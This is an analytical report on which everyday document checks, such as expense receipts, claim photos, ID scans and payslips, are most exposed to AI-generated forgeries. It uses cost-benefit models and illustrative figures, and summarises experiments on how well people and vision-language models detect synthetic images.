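# Which Everyday Document Checks Fail First Against AI Forgery

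## What everyday document checks ask a document to prove

A document check is the step at which an organisation looks at a document or photo and decides whether to act on the claim behind it, for example by repaying an employee's dinner, settling a car insurance claim, opening a bank account or letting a flat. Most of these checks are quick and cheap. They worked for a long time partly because making a convincing false receipt or payslip took skill and hours of work, and image-generating AI models have removed most of the need for both. A generative forgery is a false document or photo that someone makes or alters with a generative AI model. How vulnerable a check is to these forgeries depends first on what it has to establish and who else could confirm it.

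### Receipts, damage photos and refunds

An expense receipt is evidence that an employee paid a certain sum, at a certain place and time, on the employer's business. Under the US tax rule *Substantiation of Business Expenses for Travel, Entertainment, Gifts and Listed Property* (IRS, 1997), the employee's records must establish the amount, time, place and business purpose. The shop or hotel that issues the receipt can confirm at most the first three. The rule requires a receipt for any hotel stay and for most other spending of $75 or more, and someone other than the spender should verify the claim.

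In practice that person often looks at only a sample. HMRC's *EIM30270*, a page of the UK tax authority's staff manual, tells employers to review the receipts of randomly chosen staff without warning them, and allows some missing receipts if there are reasons for them. One model system in HMRC's *EIM30275* is for a large employer that pays travelling staff at agreed flat rates. The reviewer takes a random 10% of claims from one month in every six and compares them with diaries, work schedules and time sheets.

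A single false receipt costs little, but people who get away with one tend to submit more. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases its members investigated, found expense fraud in 13% of them. The median loss in those cases was $36,000, and the fraud typically lasted 18 months before detection. The category also includes private spending passed off as business and expenses claimed twice, so probably only some of these cases involved a false receipt. Across all kinds of fraud in the study, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators. An honest employee whose receipt looks odd will usually just have to find other proof, but an accusation of fraud would put their job at risk.

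A photo for an insurance claim has no issuer, because the claimant takes it. It has to show that the damage exists and how bad it is, but it can do much less to show when or how the damage happened. An adjuster or estimating software then puts a price on the repair. This is a routine way to settle car claims. In the US, photos accounted for 26.4% of inspections of repairable vehicles in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Auto Claims and Repair Becoming More Complex* (2026).

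A wrong decision about a claim photo can harm the insurer or the customer. If the insurer pays on a forged photo, it loses the cost of an unnecessary repair, or the difference in cost between repairing a scratch and a crushed door. If it suspects fraud, it may refuse the entire claim, since many property policies become void when the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that insurers without definitive proof often pay the undisputed part and deny the rest. FSCL, a New Zealand body that handles complaints about financial firms, upheld a refusal to pay a man who had suffered a genuine loss in a robbery but had supported his claim with false statements. A finding of fraud can also affect customers after the claim is decided. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's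 *DRN 3332271*, a UK complaint file, a lender refused a couple a mortgage because of a fraud marker left by an earlier declined insurance claim (the service's investigator did not uphold their complaint). The same service, in *DRN 4289829*, expects an insurer that alleges fraud to provide strong evidence.

According to Practical Ecommerce, shops refund customers on the basis of a photo or description, without seeing the item, when postage, handling and inspection would cost more than the goods are worth. The photo serves as evidence that the item arrived broken or faulty. A customer-service agent or an automated refund system checks it, and the sum is often too small to justify a second check. If a forgery passes (a false accept), the shop loses the price of the item. On a marketplace for private sellers, the seller can bear the loss instead. *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund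 Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, records harm to sellers who had sent sound goods. If a genuine photo or document is refused (a false reject), an honest buyer is left with a broken item and no refund.

### Identity, address and income

An image of a passport or driving licence has to provide evidence that the document is genuine and that the person presenting it is its holder. A state body issues the document, but the checker may be an employer, a letting agent or a bank clerk, or software working from a scan or phone picture, with a human examiner for cases the software cannot settle. The most detailed public description of the process is the UK Office for Digital Identities and Attributes' *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026), which became final in June. It scores the strength of evidence from 1 to 4, and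 separately scores how thoroughly the checker has tested that the evidence is genuine and belongs to the claimant.

The stakes are higher than with a receipt, because one accepted identity can be used to get jobs, tenancies, credit and benefits. If the name on the forgery belongs to a real person, that person may be harmed. Refusal can also do serious harm, and the guide warns that a service can unfairly shut people out if it demands more confidence than its risks justify. In the United States, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the federal standard for digital identity, requires a route of appeal for applicants who fail fraud checks. It also recommends offering a trained human referee to those who fail in an unattended online process.

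Portrait photos for passports and cards are checked before the document is issued. In many countries the applicant supplies the picture, and the passport office decides whether it shows the applicant. The photo has no issuer, but once the office accepts it, it becomes part of a genuine document with genuine security features, and no later examination of the paper can reveal the mistake. A British passport lasts up to ten years and nine months, so a wrong portrait can stay in use for about that long. Wrongly refusing a good photo does far less harm, since the applicant normally only has to supply a new picture and wait longer.

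Proof of address is weaker evidence because utilities and councils issue bills and letters to collect money or pass on news, with little thought of forgery. The office's guide scores a local authority letter 1 for strength, proof of a gas or electricity account 2, and a passport with a chip 4. A bank or landlord uses the bill to check whether the applicant lives where they say they do. Accepting a false one can give a fraudster a usable account or a delivery address for cards in another person's name. Refusing a genuine one harms people who have just moved or whose household bills are in a partner's name.

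Proof of income usually means payslips, tax forms or bank statements. Lenders and letting agents use it to judge whether an applicant can keep up monthly payments, so a single false payslip may support a debt many times the amount it shows. If they accept a forgery, the damage appears only later, as arrears, but an applicant they wrongly refuse loses the flat or loan at once and may never learn why. Payslips can also serve as evidence of identity. Claimants of Universal Credit, a British benefit, may use details from recent payslips with one other item, according to *How to verify your identity for Universal Credit* (2025).

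### What an image leaves out

Checkers used to have the original in front of them, whether it was a paper receipt, a dented car or a passport. Debevoise observes that banks, employers and insurers now do much of this checking from pictures. Tax rules have long allowed electronic copies to replace paper. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 97-22* (1997) lets a business destroy paper records once it has tested its imaging system and set up procedures to keep it reliable. The *Policy News Journal* of CIPP, a British payroll institute, reported in 2014–15 that UK employers no longer had to keep paper expense receipts if they held electronic copies. The paper original may therefore no longer exist when someone questions a copy.

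Identity document checks lose the most when the examiner has only an uploaded picture. The National Document Fraud Unit's *Guidance on examining identity documents (accessible)*, from the Home Office, describes how an examiner holds a page up to the light to see its watermark, shines an ultraviolet lamp on it (ordinary commercial paper glows, security paper stays dull), feels for raised ink, and tilts the document to see inks change colour and holograms shift. None of these checks can be done on an uploaded still picture. The Office for Digital Identities and Attributes therefore tells people who check visible security features in person to refuse scans, photos and photocopies. Remote checkers may use an image, but only one the user captures during the check. A landlord who accepts an emailed scan of a passport meets neither requirement.

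### Appearance, consistency and the issuer's record

Suppose an employee hands in a restaurant receipt from Leeds, dated Tuesday 3 March 2026, for £84.00 including £14.00 of VAT.

An appearance check looks at whether a receipt's logo and typeface are right, whether the paper creases like thermal paper, and whether anything a till would print is missing. It takes seconds, and one person can do it alone. *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, reports divided opinion on whether the check still works. The institute's head of data analytics thinks AI-made receipts are still fairly easy to spot, while a fraud lawyer finds such forgeries now very difficult to detect.

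A consistency check tests whether a document's contents agree with each other and with other documents. On a receipt for an £84 dinner, VAT at 20% is one sixth of the total, so £14.00 is right, and 3 March 2026 was a Tuesday. The employee's diary should show a trip to Leeds, and no colleague should have claimed the same dinner. ICAEW's article recommends this sort of cross-referencing with diaries, travel and past claims. Consistency checks can also link identity documents. In an example from the UK government's *Identity profiles*, a bus pass has a photo and an address but no name, a passport has a photo and a name, and the matching photos tie the address to the name. One person may supply all the evidence, however, which weakens the check. For example, an employee who went to Leeds but only bought a sandwich would have a diary that fits a forged receipt for an £84 dinner.

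An issuer check compares the claim with the issuer's own record or another independent record. For this receipt, that could be the restaurant's till log or the card company's record of an £84.00 payment, so how the receipt looks no longer matters. Somebody has to ask and somebody has to answer, which is why a phone call for every dinner was never realistic. Automation can reduce this work. *Introducing the document checking service* (2014) described a UK government system for identity documents that immediately matches the details a user gives against a valid record. A digital signature, a code made with the issuer's secret key that anyone can test, lets a file carry its own proof of issue. Damage photos and portraits have no issuer to ask, so the record has to come from somewhere else, such as an adjuster's visit.

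The UK scoring system gives a fair indication of how reliable these checks are. Confirming that a document looks right and does not contradict itself earns 1 point out of 4 for validity. Confirming that it matches what the guide calls an authoritative source and has not expired earns 2.

### Three ways to forge the same receipt

In full synthesis, the model generates the whole image, such as a receipt for a dinner that never took place. Every detail is invented, from the VAT number to the street address, and a consistency check could find a mistake in any of them.

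Inpainting replaces one region of a genuine image. For example, an employee might pay £34 at a restaurant, then use a model to change the total on the receipt. The logo, paper, date and address are all real, so an appearance check can detect the change only in a few square centimetres, and a consistency check has only the sums to test. Damage photos can be altered the same way, by making a dent look worse in a photo of a real car with its real number plate.

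A native-PDF edit changes the text inside a genuine PDF and keeps its fonts and layout. It suits documents that normally arrive as files, such as emailed receipts, bills, payslips and bank statements, because there is no photographed paper to look wrong. People made such edits with ordinary software before generative models existed, so only some are generative forgeries, but all of them pose the same problem for the check. All three methods leave the issuer's record unchanged.

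British document examiners use "counterfeit" for a document made from scratch and "forgery" for a genuine one that someone has altered. In its wider sense, "forgery" covers both.

### When a check has failed

A check fails when, at its present cost, it can no longer separate genuine documents from forged ones without refusing many honest people. The definition includes cost because enough money could make almost any check work. An employer could, for example, send every receipt to a forensic laboratory. It includes honest people because a shop could avoid paying out on forged refund photos by refusing every photo. A check that lets some forgeries through can still work, as long as forging costs more than it brings in. A check can also fail against only some kinds of forgery. A review that still catches invented receipts may be useless against altered totals.

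How often a check's flags are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of forgeries among all submitted documents. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 receipts and 100 are forgeries, a base rate of 1%. Its software flags 90 of the forgeries and wrongly flags 4% of the 9,900 genuine receipts, which is 396 receipts from honest employees. Of the 486 flagged receipts, fewer than one in five are forgeries. At a base rate of 10%, the same software would flag 900 forgeries and 360 genuine receipts, and about 71% of its flags would be right.

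Fraud statistics rarely give the base rate. They tend to give the share of detected forgeries that are of one type. If 18 of the 90 caught receipts came from an AI model, the share is 20%, but those 18 are only 0.18% of all receipts submitted. The share also leaves out the 10 forgeries that the software missed, all of which could be AI-made. It can also rise while the base rate stays the same. If employees who used to alter receipts by hand switch to AI, 45 of next year's 90 caught forgeries may be AI-made, which would raise the share to 50% even though the number of forgeries hasn't changed.

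The best-known figure on AI receipts comes from AppZen, a company that sells software for detecting expense fraud. ICAEW's article cites AppZen as reporting that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none in 2024. Because this is a share of fraudulent documents, it can't show how common AI-made receipts are without a count of all the receipts AppZen's software processed.

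## Which checks depend on forgery being expensive

A receipt persuades an employer because an employee who paid for dinner gets one free, while an employee who didn't has to forge one. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) describes the two models that economists use for such situations. In "costly state falsification", the claimant spends resources on building a claim that will escape detection. In "costly state verification", the insurer pays to find out whether a claim is true. Generative models have reduced the cost of falsification, but most of the cost of verification remains.

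Hiring has already gone through something similar. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Once AI is cheap and workers can also sell what they make, the work an employer sees no longer depends on effort. They cite an estimate that the link between a cover letter's quality and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived, while employers gave more weight to work histories. Former employers or clients can often confirm these, so employers were moving towards something like an issuer check. In one version of the model, purchases by weaker workers also raise the standard that the strongest must meet. Honest claimants could face the same problem if shops and insurers respond to forgeries by asking everyone for more proof.

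### The forger's decision

The expected gain from submitting a forgery is

E = p·G − (1 − p)·d·L − c

where p is the chance of acceptance, G the gain, d the chance that a refusal leads to punishment, L the cost of that punishment to the forger, and c the cost of forging. G is often smaller than the figure on the document. An employee who changes a genuine £34 bill to £84 gains £50. In an example from UTS, the University of Technology Sydney, a consultant who invents $4,000 of deductible expenses saves about $1,200 in tax.

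The inputs below are illustrative, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| | $100 expense receipt | Bank account opened with a false ID |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance, p | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gain, G | $100 | $2,000 |
| Chance of punishment after refusal, d | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Punishment, L | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of forging, c, before and after | $60, then $1 | $200, then $10 |
| Expected gain before | −$20 | $600 |
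| Expected gain after | $39 | $790 |

For the receipt, p·G is $90 and the expected punishment is 0.1 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $50, which leaves $40 to cover the cost of forging. Forging isn't worth it if it takes two hours that the employee values at $60, but it is if it costs only $1.

The bank account was already profitable for the forger at the old cost, so cheaper forging raises the profit by about a third without changing the forger's decision. The bank's protection depends on keeping p low. If it also compares the ID with the issuer's record and p drops to 0.05, the forger expects to lose $280 even when the forgery is free.

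Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies a similar test to online crime. An attack is worthwhile only if the average gain over all attempts, including failures, exceeds the cost. This would be no constraint if the cost were zero, but Herley doubts that it ever is, because criminals would then attack every target all the time. Much of the cost comes after the thief gets into an account. Banks can reverse most transfers, so someone with a stolen password needs a "money mule", a person who receives the money and sends it on by an irreversible route. Each mule is useful only once or twice.

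A false bank account carries some of the same costs, and the $2,000 in the table is net of them. An employee who submits a false receipt has none of these costs, because the employer pays the money straight into the employee's own account. Cheaper forgery therefore matters more for expense claims than for bank fraud.

Herley also distinguishes attacks that scale, where doubling the number of targets adds very little cost, from attacks that need fresh effort for each target. Forging by hand needed fresh effort every time. Image models remove most of that effort, but an employee can still claim for only so many plausible dinners, and each new bank account still needs another identity and another face. Refund claims probably come closest to scaling, because one person can hold accounts with many shops.

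Setting E to zero gives the acceptance rate at which a forger breaks even, (c + d·L) / (G + d·L). Suppose a customer wants a $20 refund from a shop that does little more than refuse when it catches a fake, so d·L is about $1. If faking the photo takes $30 worth of effort, the break-even rate is above 100%, and the fraud loses money even at a shop that accepts everything. If faking it takes $1 worth of effort, the break-even rate is just under 10%, so the fraud would still be profitable at a shop that caught eight forged photos in ten.

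### The checker's decision

An organisation that already looks at its documents can add a second check, such as matching receipts to card payments. The second check pays for itself when

k < q·r·V

where k is its cost per document, q the base rate, r the share of missed forgeries that it catches, and V the value at stake. (Strictly, q should count only the forgeries that get past the first check, which is nearly all of them once forgeries look right.) With k at $2 and r at 0.9, a $100 claim justifies the second check only if more than 2.2% of claims are forged. For a $2,000 claim the figure is 0.11%, or about one in 900.

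The current US federal standard for proving identity, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), gives some official support for an r of 0.9, because it requires that software checking identity documents accept no more than one forgery in ten. How the software does against a new kind of forgery depends on whether its testers included that kind. The standard also lets the software reject up to one genuine document in ten, and each false reject costs money to correct. If that cost is $10, the second check on a $100 claim saves money only if the base rate is above about 3.3%.

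*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic images as evidence, offers much the same rule without the arithmetic. It recommends matching the rigour of a check to the decision that depends on it. For example, accounting staff would compare a screenshot of a transfer with the ledger.

V is the value at stake for whoever pays for the check, which can differ from the total harm. On a marketplace where sellers bear the loss from false refund claims, the platform's V may be close to zero, so it has little reason to spend even $2 on a check. A bank's V likewise leaves out most of the harm to a person whose name appears on a false ID.

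The inequality also treats q as fixed, although people cheat less when they expect a check. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) includes this response in a model of insurance fraud, calibrated with theft and collision claims from a large European car insurer. In the model, the insurer's best strategy is to send a claim to investigators when its warning signs pass a threshold. Some of these investigations are worthwhile even though they cost more than the insurer expects to recover, because they discourage other claimants from cheating.

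Suppose an employer spends $2 checking each $100 receipt, 1% of receipts are forged, and the check catches 90% of the forgeries. The check recovers only 90 cents a receipt, less than it costs. But if 4% of receipts would be forged without it, dropping the check would cost $4 a receipt in false claims, compared with about $2.10 now ($2 for the check and 10 cents for the forgeries it misses). A check that deters forgery therefore tends to look unnecessary, and Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer must commit in advance to investigating.

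### What an approval threshold invites

Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest claim worth a second check, V = k / (q·r). If a company believes 1% of its receipts are forged, this threshold is about $222. Automatically approving claims below it is a reasonable way to save money, as long as claimants don't adjust to the policy.

Cheats gain by keeping claims below the threshold, where p is close to 1 and punishment, which follows only a failed claim, is unlikely. At p = 0.99, the expected gain on the $100 receipt rises from $39 to $93. A cheat can also submit several small claims in place of a large one. The detection company AppZen reports that employees keep their false receipts under these limits, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

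Small forged claims can add up. The median expense fraud in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' study was $36,000 over a typical 18 months, or about $2,000 a month, the equivalent of ten $200 claims. The company may not notice that its threshold is out of date, because it estimates q from the larger claims it examines. If 5% of the small receipts were forged, the threshold should be $44.

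Random checks below the threshold would deter employees cheaply. Suppose an employer compares a few small receipts with card records and dismisses anyone it catches, so that d is close to 1 and L is still $5,000. A $100 forgery then loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 2%, even if forging is free. With r at 0.9, the employer needs to check about one receipt in 45, at an average cost of four cents a receipt. HMRC's model system checks 10% of claims in one month out of six, or about one claim in 60 over the year.

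The calculation assumes that employees know roughly how likely they are to be caught and that the employer penalizes those it catches. It also doesn't apply to strangers. For the $20 refund, where d·L is only $1, a shop would need to catch more than 95% of forgeries to make them unprofitable.

### How official guides rank evidence

Government guides to checking identity rank documents partly by how hard they are to forge. In the UK guide from the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, a document's strength score depends on its security features, the information it contains and how carefully the issuer checked the person. At score 2, a physical document needs features that people can't reproduce without specialist knowledge or information. At score 3, it needs features that people can't reproduce without specialist equipment. At score 4, all the digital information on the document needs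 cryptographic protection that can prove who issued it.

Generative models now supply much of the specialist knowledge needed to forge a document, but not the equipment, so it is still difficult to make a physical card that passes an examination by hand and under a lamp. If the checker accepts a picture, however, the forger only needs an image of the card. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, notes that a fully synthetic document need not involve any genuine card or hologram, which weakens detection methods that look for reflections or traces of printing and scanning. Neither the knowledge nor the equipment helps a forger produce a valid digital signature, which requires the issuer's secret key.

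The UK guide accepts weak evidence but requires other checks to compensate. It warns that a checker may be unable to test whether something like a council letter is genuine. One route to "low confidence" in a person's identity accepts a document with a strength of 1 that only has to look right. The checker must also find a record of the person's dealings with other organisations over time, search counter-fraud data, and either match the person to a photo or ask them questions an impostor would struggle to answer. Another route reaches the same level with a driving licence, which has a strength of 3. It doesn't require the history or the fraud search, but the checker must confirm the licence's security features or match it to an authoritative source.

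The UK system doesn't add strength scores together, so three weak letters can't count as a strong one. Multiple pieces of evidence must come from different organisations, or from one organisation that used a different identity check for each. This requirement made forgery harder when each letter took separate work. A person using an image model can now make letters from a council, a solicitor and a gas company for little more than the cost of one, so the requirement helps mainly if the checker can contact at least one of the three.

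The US standard is stricter about evidence that nobody can confirm. Temoshok and colleagues divide evidence into FAIR, STRONG and SUPERIOR, and even FAIR evidence must have security features that make it hard to reproduce and details that a checker can validate with an authoritative or credible source. That source is the issuer, a body with access to the issuer's data, or a regulated body whose records trace back to one. Their examples of FAIR evidence include bank and phone accounts but not utility bills or payslips. The applicant proves control of a bank account by logging in or by reporting the value of a tiny test payment, not by submitting a picture of a statement. A physical driving licence is STRONG, and a US passport, whose chip carries a digital signature, is SUPERIOR.

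For documents checked remotely, the standard also requires the applicant to capture the image live during the session. Temoshok and colleagues warn that this doesn't stop every attack, since a fraudster may be able to replace the camera feed with forged images or video. Live capture still raises c and lowers p compared with an emailed scan.

Both guides deal only with identity, but their criteria also work for other documents. Paper receipts and payslips usually have few features that are hard to copy, but the issuer could confirm whether they are genuine. A photo of a broken vase has neither security features nor an issuer.

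### A predicted order of failure

An organisation will probably keep relying on an appearance check longest where a better check costs the most relative to the claim. The figures below are again illustrative, and r is 0.9 throughout.

| Practice | Value at stake | Independent check | Base rate above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo for a refund | $20 | Return and inspection, $15 | 83% |
| Photo for a small car claim | $1,000 | Adjuster's visit, $150 | 17% |
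| Expense receipt | $100 | Card record, $2 | 2.2% |
| Utility bill as proof of address | $2,000 | Code posted to the address, $5 | 0.28% |
| Payslip for a tenancy | $5,000 | Asking the employer, $10 | 0.22% |
| ID for a bank account | $2,000 | Issuer's record, $2 | 0.11% |

Refund photos will probably fail first. The shop has little leverage over the customer, and requiring a return that costs more than the goods isn't worthwhile, however common fraud is.

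Automatic approval of expense receipts will probably fail next. The table alone would put small car claims ahead of it, but an employee can submit receipts every week, while a driver who claims every month soon attracts attention. A policyholder also risks losing cover for genuine damage. The order could reverse for insurers that settle small claims automatically from photos. The receipt check will be much easier to fix, since employers can compare receipts with existing card records, and checking a small random sample may be enough.

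Photo checks on small damage claims should fail next. An adjuster's visit is more likely to be worth its cost on a larger claim. At $10,000, a visit pays for itself if more than 1.7% of claims are forged, so insurers will probably stop settling large claims from photos alone once they notice a problem.

Utility bills and payslips are harder to classify. Native-PDF edits may already have defeated the appearance check on an emailed bill or payslip. The stakes easily justify a better check, so landlords who still accept the PDF probably do so out of habit or because they have no quick way to ask the issuer. Emailed pictures of identity documents belong in the same group. Identity checks with live capture should hold out longer, and those that use the issuer's record or the signature on a passport chip should fail last, because a better-looking image doesn't help a forger pass them.

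Passport portraits are hard to place in this order. Few people have a reason to submit an altered portrait, and a passport office can compare portraits with earlier photos or take the picture itself. It may have no earlier photo of a first-time applicant, though. Portrait checks are probably not among the first to fail, but each failure is serious.

### Cheap templates, honest claimants and the fear of dismissal

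One objection is that templates and photo editors had made forgery cheap long before image models appeared. AppZen says false receipts used to come from templates. For identity documents, *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) concludes that underground sellers still appear to rely mainly on templates and ordinary editing, and use generative AI only in a minor role. If a template had already cut an employee's cost to $5, image models have raised the value of the $100 forgery only from $35 to $39.

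But the $5 applies only to people who knew where to find a template and how to use it. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes how users can increasingly specify in plain language work that once needed specialised image-editing skill. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the change is in the economics of deception, since more people can now attempt it and keep trying until the result looks right. That may raise p as well as lower c.

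The objection is strongest for identity documents, because a fraudster could already pay a specialist to forge them. This is one reason to expect identity document checks to fail later. The objection is weakest for damage photos. A template can supply the layout of a receipt, but it can't put a crack in a particular customer's vase, so the cost of forgery has probably fallen most for photos.

Most people also don't cheat, even when they could get away with it. Dionne and colleagues allow for this by giving each person a private "moral cost" of fraud, which would be one more term to subtract in the forger's formula. At the old cost, even an employee with no scruples would have lost money by forging the $100 receipt. At the new cost, forging it is worthwhile for anyone whose moral cost is below $39. If that is three employees in 100, and they forge all their receipts, q is 3% and a second check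 on every receipt pays for itself. If it is one in 100, checking every receipt wastes money and sampling makes more sense.

The lower figure may be nearer the truth. AppZen has a commercial interest in making the problem look large, yet its co-founder describes fake receipts as a very small percentage of the total, with a small share of employees responsible, according to Treasury News Network. The honesty of most applicants is much less reassuring for a $2,000 claim, where one forgery in 900 is enough to justify the check.

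The last objection is that trust and employment deter staff, but they do so only if forgeries risk being refused. An employee has a salary and a reference to lose, the $500 in d·L, which now far outweighs the $1 cost of forging. If employees believe the chance of acceptance has risen from 90% to 99%, the expected punishment falls from $50 to $5, even if the employer's rules stay the same. An employer who relies on loyalty and a glance at each receipt may therefore gradually lose the deterrent, and random comparisons with card records would restore it.

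Landlords have less power to punish forgery. An applicant caught with a false payslip can usually apply for another flat, so d is close to zero until the tenancy begins.

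## Experiments on whether people can spot forged documents

Whether a forged document is accepted depends partly on how well the person checking it can spot the forgery. Since 2025, researchers have tested this with photos of receipts and damage, edited bank statements, and portraits.

The experiment closest to everyday claims is in *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), from the Université de Montréal. The researchers collected 200 genuine photos of the kind people send in with a complaint or claim, 20 in each of ten categories such as receipts, car damage, spoiled food and broken electronics. An AI model described each photo, and six image generators each made a counterpart from the description. The 1,200 synthetic images and the genuine photos make up the SLED-1400 dataset. Because every forgery is fully synthetic, the experiment can't show whether people notice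 inpainting, where most of the photo is real. The researchers also kept the first usable image from each generator. A forger could make several and submit the best one, so real forgeries may be harder to spot.

The 136 participants were adults without forensic training. Each judged ten genuine and ten synthetic images, knowing that some might be AI-generated, and could answer real, synthetic or unsure. The images were small and participants couldn't zoom in, because Tan and colleagues wanted to imitate the screens that insurers and online shops use. When participants gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8% of the time. They missed 34.6% of the synthetic images and rejected 35.8% of the genuine ones.

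Detection rates varied widely by generator. Participants caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 52.5% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They did slightly better than chance even on the last two, because they called only 35.8% of genuine photos synthetic, although Tan and colleagues describe those results as no better than chance. Averaging their accuracy on genuine photos and on Gemini-3-Pro-Image forgeries gives about 56%, far too low to justify refusing a claim.

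Participants were worst at spotting synthetic photos of the kind shops receive with refund requests. They missed synthetic photos of damaged electronics 43.1% of the time, spoiled food 39.0% and clothing defects 38.3%, compared with 29.1% for receipts and 27.8% for car damage. This fits the prediction that refund photos will fail first, although each figure is based on fewer than 200 judgements and some of the difference may be due to chance.

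Looking for longer didn't help. Participants were right 72.0% of the time in the fastest fifth of their answers, which typically took 12 seconds, and 60.6% in the slowest fifth, which typically took about two minutes. Hurrying probably doesn't make people more accurate, since they would have spent longest on the images they found hardest. But the result suggests that telling staff to look more carefully won't make an appearance check reliable. Participants didn't improve with practice either, scoring 63.2% on their first five images and 64.2% on their last five. Their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. They were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7, and 82% when they rated it 7.

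### Why people reject genuine receipts

Receipts produced the most false rejections. Participants called 51.3% of the genuine ones synthetic.

Their written explanations suggest why. People who wrongly rejected a receipt mentioned creases that didn't join up, a warped outline or uneven text, all normal in a phone photo of thermal paper. Many were already looking for garbled text, so Tan and colleagues doubt that more advice to do so would help. They suggest teaching people to recognise ordinary flaws in genuine photos, but they haven't tested this. Some participants may also have struggled with unfamiliar foreign formats, since the genuine images came from public collections and web searches and 98% of the written explanations were in Chinese. An accounts clerk who sees receipts from the same hotels every week might do better.

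Half the images in the experiment were forgeries, a far higher share than any employer is likely to face. If staff at the employer in the earlier example, with 100 forgeries among 10,000 receipts, judged them as the participants did, they would catch about 71 forgeries. They would also flag 51.3% of the 9,900 genuine receipts, or about 5,079. About 1.4% of the 5,150 flagged receipts would be forged, barely more than the 1% among all the receipts.

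The same calculation for other base rates, and for photos of car damage (where participants rejected 38.0% of the genuine images), gives these results:

| Base rate | Flagged receipts that are forged | Flagged car damage photos that are forged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 50%, as in the experiment | 58% | 66% |

The 1% base rate is an assumption. VentaVid, which develops technology for capturing evidence, reviewed 18 national insurance markets for *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026) and found no published measurement of the share of claim photos that are AI-generated or digitally manipulated. But most flags on receipts would be wrong at any base rate below about 42%.

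The flags are even less useful when a forger uses a strong generator. Participants caught 48.5% of all Gemini-3-Pro-Image forgeries. If staff caught forged receipts at that rate, a flagged receipt would be no more likely to be forged than an unflagged one.

Honest employees would be asked for more proof on about half of their receipts. If each wrong flag costs $10 to sort out and each receipt is for $100, the employer would spend about $5 a receipt on false alarms to save at most 71 cents. Managers would probably start ignoring the flags, or staff would stop raising them.

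Insurance customers have more to lose, because an insurer that suspects fraud may refuse the whole claim. At the participants' error rates, an insurer would suspect 38 of every 100 drivers who sent photos of genuine damage. Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or denying legitimate claims. A complete denial can escalate into a bad-faith dispute, and regulators may take an interest if an insurer's controls flag legitimate claims.

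### AI models given the same photos

Tan and colleagues also showed all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models that accept pictures: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. Each model judged 200 genuine photos and called none of them synthetic. But on average the models caught only 44.1% of the synthetic images, and 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Detection rates for that generator ranged from 1% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 14% for Gemini 3 Flash.

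These models would wrongly reject far fewer honest claimants than the human participants did. Still, a model that accepts all 200 genuine photos could have an actual false reject rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, if 1% of submitted photos were forged and the model caught the average 44.1% of them, only about 23% of its flags would be correct. An approval is much weaker evidence than a flag, since the models would also approve almost every forgery from the strongest generator.

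The models' cautious answers understate their ability to detect forgeries. Tan and colleagues combined each answer with its stated confidence to rank the images by how suspicious they were. AUC measures such a ranking as the chance that a random forgery ranks above a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro 0.78 and GPT-5.1 0.75, compared with 0.69 for people and 0.61 for Qwen3-VL. A lower threshold for calling an image synthetic would therefore catch more forgeries but would also reject some genuine items. The confidence ratings are misleading on their own, however. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time at 7.

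Using several models together doesn't help much, because they make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People's mistakes overlapped less with the models'. For example, all four models confidently accepted a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, but a participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food that way. Still, people and models were both wrong on 15.2% of the images. Tan and colleagues tried three specialised detectors, published between 2020 and 2023. One caught none of the synthetic images and the best caught 9.2%.

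### Insurance professionals and loan reviewers

The widely repeated claim that insurance adjusters are right only half the time probably comes from a study by Milliman, an actuarial consultancy. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judged car damage photos with 50% accuracy and that even experienced professionals did no better than chance. Niels van der Laan, a Milliman partner, told the Dutch Association of Insurers in an interview that each participant saw 20 images, including flat tyres, hail damage and broken mirrors, and that the average score was 46%. He said age and experience with AI or fraud detection made no significant difference. The two averages may differ because Milliman also invited readers to take an online photo quiz.

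The Milliman result is weaker evidence than the popular version suggests. Milliman's summary and the interview give neither the number of participants nor separate error rates for genuine and altered photos. "Experienced professionals" may include people who aren't adjusters, and a small sample could hide a real benefit of experience. Milliman also has a commercial interest, since its *AI Solutions* page lists a fraud-detection product. Still, the result broadly agrees with the Montreal experiment, where participants did little better against the strongest generators.

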